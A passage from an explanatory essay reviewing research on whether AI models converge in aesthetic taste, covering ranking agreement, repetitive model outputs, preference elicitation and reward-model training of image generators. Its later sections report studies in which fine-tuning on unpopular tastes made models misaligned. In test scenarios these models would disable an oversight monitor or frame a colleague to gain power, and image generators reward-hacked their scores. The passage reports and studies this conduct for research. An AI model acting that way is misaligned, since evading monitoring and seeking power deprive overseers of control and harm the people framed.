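*W* = (variance of the items' average ranks) / (variance if all the rankings were identical)

If every model ranks the videos in the same order, the average ranks are as spread out as possible and *W* is 1. If the models disagree, the average ranks bunch together in the middle and *W* falls. However, *W* depends on the number of rankings. Random rankings give about 0.17 for six judges and 0.04 for 28. A fairer comparison converts *W* into the average rank correlation between two judges, where *m* is the number of judges:

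average correlation = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

| | Songs | Music videos |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 6 | 28 |
| *W*, lowest and highest of the 14 groups | 0.14 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.77 |
| Average correlation between two configurations | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

Agreement about songs was thus close to zero for some groups, and the gap between songs and videos is wider than the values of *W* suggest. One audio configuration ranked "Hold On Tight" by aespa second out of 30 songs, while two others ranked it last. The songs and videos were judged by different models, so the gap may exist because the audio models process audio less well than the video models process video.

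The instructions make it doubtful that either set of rankings expresses the models' own taste. Each model was told that it was an experienced critic and "a devoted, long-time fan" of the group, and was asked which song or video was better. It was also given a list of things to consider, which for videos included choreography, camera work, styling, editing and production value. Models could agree closely by applying such a list as critics do, without liking any of the songs or videos.

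No people ranked the videos, so Wang and colleagues used YouTube views about a week after release as a substitute. The models' combined ranking correlated with views at 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, but only the first result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If the models agreed with each other only because of what they share with YouTube audiences, squaring the last two figures suggests that their rankings would correlate at about 0.16 for TWICE and 0.13 for IVE. They actually correlated at 0.64 and 0.68 on average. Views also depend on marketing and on how famous a group was at the time, so the models may have more in common with human taste than this implies, but much of their agreement probably has another source.

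The audio results weakly suggest that larger models agree more. The rankings from two configurations of a model with 4 billion weights correlated at 0.02, while those from two configurations of an 8-billion-weight model in the same family correlated at 0.43. The largest model, Qwen3-Omni, has 30 billion weights. When it answered without reasoning first, its rankings were closer to those of the 8-billion model than to those of the 4-billion one. But when it reasoned first, its rankings correlated slightly negatively with all the others, including its own without reasoning. Three models are too few to establish whether size affects agreement. The video models range from 1 to 38 billion weights and would allow a better test, but Wang and colleagues comment on the effects of model family and reasoning rather than size.

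### Agreement that comes from the method

Two models can also agree because their material was prepared in the same way. Kovalenko and colleagues also scored their scans of buildings with two older programs, one trained on ratings of photographs (NIMA) and one on ratings of artworks (SAAN). The two programs' scores for parts such as columns, vaults and floors correlated at about 0.98, the closest match in the study.

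Each program gives a single score per image, so the researchers had a third program divide every view into regions, then gave all the points in a region the same score. Both sets of scores therefore had identical boundaries, which tended to follow changes in material and light. Both programs also respond strongly to brightness, contrast and texture. Kovalenko and colleagues attribute much of the agreement to the shared division into regions.

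The programs could be compared with people only on photographs that people had rated. On masked crops of these, NIMA's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of up to 0.38, while SAAN's never exceeded 0.04. If the two programs' scores had correlated at 0.98 on these crops, as they did on buildings, SAAN's correlation with human ratings would have been at least 0.19. Their near-perfect agreement on buildings therefore does not hold for images in general.

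Another method gave more interesting results. Five networks compared each point of a scan with the phrase "beautiful object", and at first their scores for parts of buildings hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.04. Kovalenko and colleagues suspected that the names of the parts were interfering, since a network may place "beautiful object" closer to "decoration" than to "floor" simply because of how people use the words. They removed this influence from each point's code *x*:

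adjusted code = *x* − (*x* · *d*) *d*

Here *d* is the network's code for the name of the part, scaled to length 1, and *x* · *d* measures how much of *x* lies in that direction. Average agreement rose to 0.35. After the adjustment, the four networks that could identify parts of buildings reasonably well had correlations with one another from 0.31 to 0.73. The fifth, which could not identify the parts, remained the outlier.

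This is slight evidence that better networks agree more about beauty, or at least about which pictures the word "beautiful" goes with. All five networks learned to link pictures with words through language training, so they could have learned the same usage from people. Their combined scores were also unrelated to those from the other methods.

### What models write

What a model produces when it has a free choice might be more revealing than how it ranks pictures. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), more than 70 language models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between lists, with 1 meaning that they point in exactly the same direction. Among the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers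 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

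The river metaphor also persisted in newer models, appearing in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 of them. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, which also included love, silence and beauty. The models may have learned the comparison from people, who have used it since Heraclitus, but neither team measured how often people use it today.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with people as well as with one another. Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a cheese, a painter and so on, in one word each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When he told the models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were less varied than people's.

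A model can exaggerate human agreement without having any taste. Suppose 40% of people name the oak first and the rest name many different trees. Every model that has learned these proportions and always gives the most likely answer will say "oak" every time. The models' answers converge because they have the same knowledge and all give the safest answer.

### Pictures that drift towards the same scenes

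In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a sentence, the second model described it in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. The researchers ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, using 100 very different starting sentences and seven levels of randomness. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

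Most of the loops ended in a few kinds of scene, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call them "visual elevator music". They count 12 motifs, but that number comes from a rule of thumb for dividing data into clusters, and the same rule gave between 14 and 20 when they analysed each level of randomness separately. Loops that paired one of four image generators with one of four describing models also ended in generic scenes, though the scenes varied somewhat between pairs.

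A description leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually accompanies those words, so each round moves the picture closer to something typical. This resembles what happened when people copied rhythms and their small errors accumulated until they reached a familiar pattern. Hintze and colleagues make a similar comparison with stories that people retell from memory. Neither model chooses between two pictures, so the loops don't show that the models prefer lighthouses. The instructions also asked for a description in "vivid, artistic terms", which probably favoured dramatic scenes.

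A model can repeat the same imagery without other models sharing it. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) includes three pictures of marriage and three of freedom by a newer image generator, GPT-Image-2. Wedding rings and hearts recur in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds recur in the freedom pictures, but other models depicted the same ideas differently.

### Shared data or a side effect of training

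Hintze attributes the motifs largely to bias in the training data. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, he says that what the millions of training images have in common "is what we take pictures of". If he is right, the lighthouses reflect human taste only indirectly. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the loops with models trained on different pictures.

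For language models, the data can't be the whole explanation. Parikh found that, of all the answers the models gave, their favourite was the word most common in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. If models chose among those answers in proportion to that frequency, the favourite would make up about 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%.

Parikh also followed three openly published models through the stages of their training. Their answers moved most towards those of other models when developers fine-tuned them on examples of good replies, and later stages changed little. Two other teams whose work he cites studied some of the same models and concluded that this step strengthens tendencies already present after pre-training. On this account, models acquire similar leanings from similar data, and fine-tuning strengthens those leanings until nearly all the models give the same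 answer.

Reward models may add to the effect. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely among answers of similar quality. If a reward model gives a higher score to one of two answers that people like equally, training on its scores will make the other answer rarer.

If intelligence produced the agreement, the agreement should grow steadily as models improve. In Parikh's data, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models do give more conventional answers than their predecessors, but the latest generation of Claude models reverses the trend. Once he accounts for companies selling models in several tiers, there is no overall trend. The least conventional models were mostly fine-tuned only lightly or tuned to play characters. The agreement also weakens easily when the prompt changes, which would presumably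 not happen with a deep preference. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers.

### Whether preferences grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested directly whether more capable models want more similar things. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which each model would prefer. They then assigned every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ for each model, chosen to fit

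*P*(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses *x* about 76% of the time.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had values more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is overlapping pre-training data, and compare the trend with the growing similarity of models' internal representations. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. In more than 60% of cases, the largest models named the option they had valued most.

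Part of the convergence may come from weaker models answering less consistently. If two models' true values correlate at *r*, then

measured correlation = *r* × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the true correlation between two models' values is 0.8, the measured correlation would be 0.4 when both sets of values are measured with a reliability of 0.5, and 0.76 when the reliability is 0.95. If the second pair were the more capable one, it would look much more alike even though the underlying agreement was the same. This is a serious possibility because, in Mazeika and colleagues' results, the weaker models were less decisive and gave contradictory answers more often.

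The models were not necessarily converging on human values either. By this method, GPT-4o's answers appeared to equate about ten American lives with one Japanese life, which few people would endorse.

Others question whether such answers reveal preferences at all, since the choice has no consequences for the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. But it also reports a gap between the fitted values and the models' behaviour, so a model can apparently rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by the ranking.

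Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Two models' rankings of ten types of question typically correlated at about 0.79, and their rankings of paid work from nine industries at 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked, then composed questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all other types. The more capable a model was, the more it tended to cut short tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, relative to creative ones, such as inventing metaphors.

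These choices come closer to taste than the K-pop rankings do, because nobody asked the models to judge as a critic or guess what people like. In the rankings of paid work, models tended to resemble others of similar capability. Capability might be responsible, but such models may also have had similar training, and *AI Revealed Preferences* does not separate the two explanations. The models were choosing work to do, so a preference for metaphors over alphabetical lists doesn't show which metaphors they would find beautiful.

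## Training experiments that change a model's taste

Retraining a model to have a different taste tests the orthogonality thesis more directly than comparing finished models, which shows only which tastes training happened to produce. If the model's taste changes and its abilities don't, taste and ability can vary separately, at least in that model. A change in the model's other values would not undermine that conclusion, but a change in its abilities might.

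### Fine-tuning on unpopular preferences

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short exchanges about taste. In each, the user asks an open question about a subject such as music, architecture or atmosphere, and the model replies with a preference that few people share. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) prints some examples, including a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos and for Soviet-era housing blocks.

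The experiment grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation or lies also tended to express unpopular tastes, though they hadn't been trained to. Woodruff tested whether training a model to express unpopular tastes would, in turn, make it misaligned.

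On average, 15.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the wide-ranging questions from the original research were misaligned. The training examples contained nothing obviously harmful. Woodruff had picked some unpopular preferences and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to generate more, without mentioning harm.

Training on a control dataset of popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused much less misalignment. Woodruff also made four datasets with longer answers, varying how popular the preferences were and how strongly the model expressed them. Unpopular preferences caused misalignment even when the model stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The misalignment therefore seems to arise because the tastes are unpopular, not because the model is trained to express opinions, although Woodruff relied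 on language models to confirm that the tastes were unpopular.

The experiment changed the model's stated preferences. Choosing recorder solos over string quartets when nobody had asked for its opinion would be better evidence that the model's taste had changed, but the experiment did not test for this.

### Whether the model's abilities survived

Woodruff reports no test of capability, so the experiment can't show that taste changed while capability stayed the same. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a few abilities after training models on the same kind of data. Qwen2.5-32B became substantially worse at counting the words in a text and lost nearly all its ability to tell its own summaries of news articles from Claude's. Training the same model on bad medical advice instead made it better at counting words, so fine-tuning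 doesn't always damage that skill. Both skills are narrow, so these results are weak evidence about the model's reasoning or planning.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 unpopular preferences and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it eight questions 150 times each. Of the 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.88%) were misaligned. They also fine-tuned the model on 200 harmless, factually correct answers that mentioned manure, stool samples and similar things. The misalignment rate was 4.52%, though these training answers expressed no unpopular taste in art or music.

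Gupta and colleagues conclude that such results don't distinguish a change of values from a loss of ability or a general weakening of the model's safety training. The exact rates are also unreliable. When they rescored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Why strange tastes might bring bad behaviour

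A commenter on Woodruff's post suggested that a language model infers who wrote a text. When it encounters bizarre tastes, it may infer that the author is most likely "cartoonishly evil" and then answer other questions as that author would. On this account, the model has learned from human writing that people who profess awful taste are often trying to provoke.

Another reader proposed two ways to test whether the model is inferring a provocative author. Someone who names an uncool band with a smirk probably wants a reaction, while someone who is embarrassed to like it probably just likes the band. If the model is picking up on provocation, training on sheepish confessions of bad taste should do less harm, and so should training on tastes that are normal in their setting, such as praise for funeral doom on a heavy-metal forum. Woodruff's training on mildly stated preferences comes close to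 the first test and still caused misalignment, but stating a preference mildly is not the same as being embarrassed by it.

Another reader argued that taste, morality and belief all involve a sense of what one ought to prefer, do or think, and that training adjusts them together because it has a single target. Yet another asked whether the model had become evil or had merely come to favor unpopular views, since flat-earth theory is unpopular too. This reader suggested testing the model on views that are popular but unhelpful, such as the advice to follow your passion, which an evil model should endorse and one that merely favors unpopular views should reject.

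Tagade and colleagues' results make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 was merely giving unpopular answers after training on unpopular tastes. They tested it in invented scenarios where it could disable a system that monitored it or frame a colleague to gain more power. They averaged the results with its rate of misaligned answers and its error rate on a test of truthfulness. The average rose from 0.03 before the training to 0.49 afterwards.

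The idea of an evil author also has problems. When Tagade and colleagues asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. This looks more like a disrupted character than a consistent villain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice misbehaved most on requests that resembled their training data. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still lists three competing explanations: a harmful persona, the intentions that the data implies, and properties of the training process.

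### Easily changed, or tied to other values

One reading of Woodruff's result favours the orthogonality thesis. A modest amount of fine-tuning made a capable model profess tastes that most people dislike. If greater intelligence led minds towards human taste, one might expect this change to take more fine-tuning, though there is little evidence on capability.

On the other reading, taste in a model trained on human text is tied to honesty, helpfulness and many other traits, so changing one value affects the others. Human-like taste might then come with other human-like values, and developers who want an honest and helpful model might also get one with conventional taste.

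However, training can change a model's taste without causing much misalignment. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes while instructing it that it was a malicious, evil assistant, so that it would associate the strange answers with the instruction. They also added the original model's descriptions of itself to the training data. When tested without the instruction, the resulting model showed negligible misalignment, and its tastes were still less mainstream than those of the original GPT-4.1, though it had learned fewer of the unpopular tastes than a model trained without these precautions.

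Li and colleagues weakened the link between unpopular preferences and misalignment in a simpler way. They rewrote the same preferences as computer code, so that the model learned to write a function that returns its favourite kind of music. Across this and two other datasets, changing the format but not the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If bad taste and bad morals were deeply linked, the format should matter less.

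The link therefore seems to come from how people write about taste and how models generalise from that writing, rather than from intelligence. A learner that had never read human text would have no reason to associate recorder solos with malice. A more capable language model might make the association more readily, since it would presumably be better at guessing what kind of person wrote a text. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 had a higher misalignment rate than the Llama model, but the two studies used different judges.

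### How a reward model teaches taste

Developers of image generators change taste on purpose, usually in the direction of what people like. They show people two pictures made from the same request and record which one each person prefers. A reward model then learns to give every picture a score *s*, often by assuming that

*P*(person prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*))))

If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers *A* is about 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. Many reward models start from CLIP or a similar network called BLIP, so their scores can depend on the user's request.

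The generator then trains on the scores. In a method described by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, it makes 16 pictures for each request, and the reward model scores them all. Each picture's advantage is

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The algorithm makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely in future and the others less likely. The advantages don't depend on how widely the scores are spread. Four pictures with scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four with scores of 21.47, 21.49, 21.51 and 21.53. According to *Pref-GRPO* (2025), this leads generators to optimize for tiny differences in score that have little to do with real improvement.

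A reward model predicts what people prefer, so it converges with them only in knowledge. Training the generator changes which pictures it tends to make, which is closer to a change of taste.

### Requests for unattractive pictures

Such a taste is easiest to detect when it conflicts with an instruction. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to specify qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. Ten image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. The researchers then tested which of the two pictures reward models scored higher for the rewritten caption. The correct answer was the picture that a large vision-language model judged closer to that caption, and the vision-language model's judgments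 agreed well with people's.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 all started from CLIP or BLIP, which should do well on this task because they were trained to match pictures with text. Training on human preferences apparently made the three newer models worse at it. HPSv3, the newest, scored the wrong picture higher more than half the time.

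A poster by Guo and colleagues describes a narrower test with faces edited to show different emotions. When the request was for an angry face, HPSv3 scored a happy one higher 81% of the time. BLIP chose correctly 96% of the time.

Some generators had acquired the same leaning. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev that was trained further with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores as rewards. About 64% of the time, when asked for an unattractive picture, it produced one that was no closer to the request than its ordinary picture. The pictures it made for these requests had an average HPSv3 score of 12.8, compared with 9.1 for Flux Dev and 2.7 for Google's Nano Banana, which followed such requests much better. However, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore was not significantly worse than the original at following them, so this kind of training doesn't always cause the problem.

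DanceFlux and Flux Dev share a design and most of their training, but they differ in how strongly they favour conventional beauty. This is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But the comparison doesn't hold capability constant, because DanceFlux had become worse at following instructions, which is one of a generator's main abilities.

Reward models also give low scores to admired works of art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while ordinary pictures from Nano Banana averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98. Some paintings scored below zero. About 10,000 real artworks scored significantly lower than AI-generated images, and some reward models ranked them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

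The low scores for paintings may reflect unfamiliarity, since these reward models trained mainly on photographs and AI-generated pictures. Guo and colleagues reply that the low scores discourage generators from producing such styles whatever the cause. This is a reasonable argument about harm. But unfamiliarity also bears on convergence, because a person who understood why people value pictures could extend that understanding to a new medium, and the reward models evidently can't.

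Guo and colleagues attribute the leaning to models doing what their developers trained them to do, not to a technical failure. They object to the training target, an imaginary average person, and cite Helliwell's case against full aesthetic alignment. They also worry about "reversed alignment". Users who keep receiving glossy pictures may learn to prefer them, and their new preferences then become training data for the next model. Agreement between people and machines could then grow because human taste had changed. This is speculation, since they have not measured any change in users' taste.

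### Pushing a score too far

A reward model can rank ordinary pictures correctly and still be a bad guide for a generator. Suppose people's liking for colour depends on its intensity *x*:

liking = 2*x* − *x*²

Liking rises from 0 for a grey picture to a peak of 1 at *x* = 1, then falls. If the reward model learned only from pictures with *x* between 0 and 1, it could use *x* as the score and rank every pair of them correctly. A generator trained on this score will keep adding colour. At *x* = 3 the score is 3 but liking is −3, so people would prefer the grey picture.

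Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and something very similar happens in real generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS scores. Its pictures became oversaturated, with duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. After about 1,200 training steps, the measurements began to collapse. In *Pref-GRPO*, a generator's pictures deteriorated from around step 160 while its HPSv2 reward kept rising.

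Other scores have different biases. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that favoured pictures of people, so the generator added unrequested human figures, and it also drifted towards an anime style. The generator's reward and a separate preference score rose together early in training, but the separate score later levelled off or fell. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that optimising an aesthetic score without restraint steadily lowered two other preference scores.

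Training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore raised its average score from 21.70 to 22.82. Mao and colleagues then had twelve experts compare pictures that the original and trained generators made from 100 requests. The experts judged the trained generator to be worse on image quality, which covers realism, structure and freedom from distortion.

The researchers also trained a generator without preference scores, teaching it to make pictures that the self-supervised network DINOv2 could not distinguish from those of another generator. Its average PickScore was only 21.90, but the experts preferred its image quality to that of the PickScore-trained generator 93.5% of the time. Once a generator had been trained heavily on PickScore, a higher score no longer meant that people would consider its pictures better made.

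These reward models had therefore learned correlates of human taste, such as vivid colour, smiling faces and the presence of people. The correlates are good enough to predict choices between ordinary pictures, but they no longer predict human preferences reliably when a generator is optimised for the highest possible score. Hong and colleagues showed this mismatch between scores and human judgment using 202 pairs of generated pictures. In each pair, people had identified one picture as free of visible faults and the other as flawed. HPS gave the faultless picture the higher score 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A widely used model called Aesthetic Score did so only 42% of the time.

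Better reward models can narrow the gap. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to develop instructions that enabled a vision-language model to choose the faultless picture 80% of the time. Adding that model's score to the reward made the generator's pictures more realistic. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports that training on its reward model improved pictures, as judged by people who didn't know which generator had made them, so over-optimisation is avoidable. Developers can also stop training before the pictures deteriorate, although *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this doesn't remove the cause. In each case, the correction comes from people or from pictures chosen as good examples. These experiments give no evidence that a generator trained on a flawed score would return to human taste without such correction.
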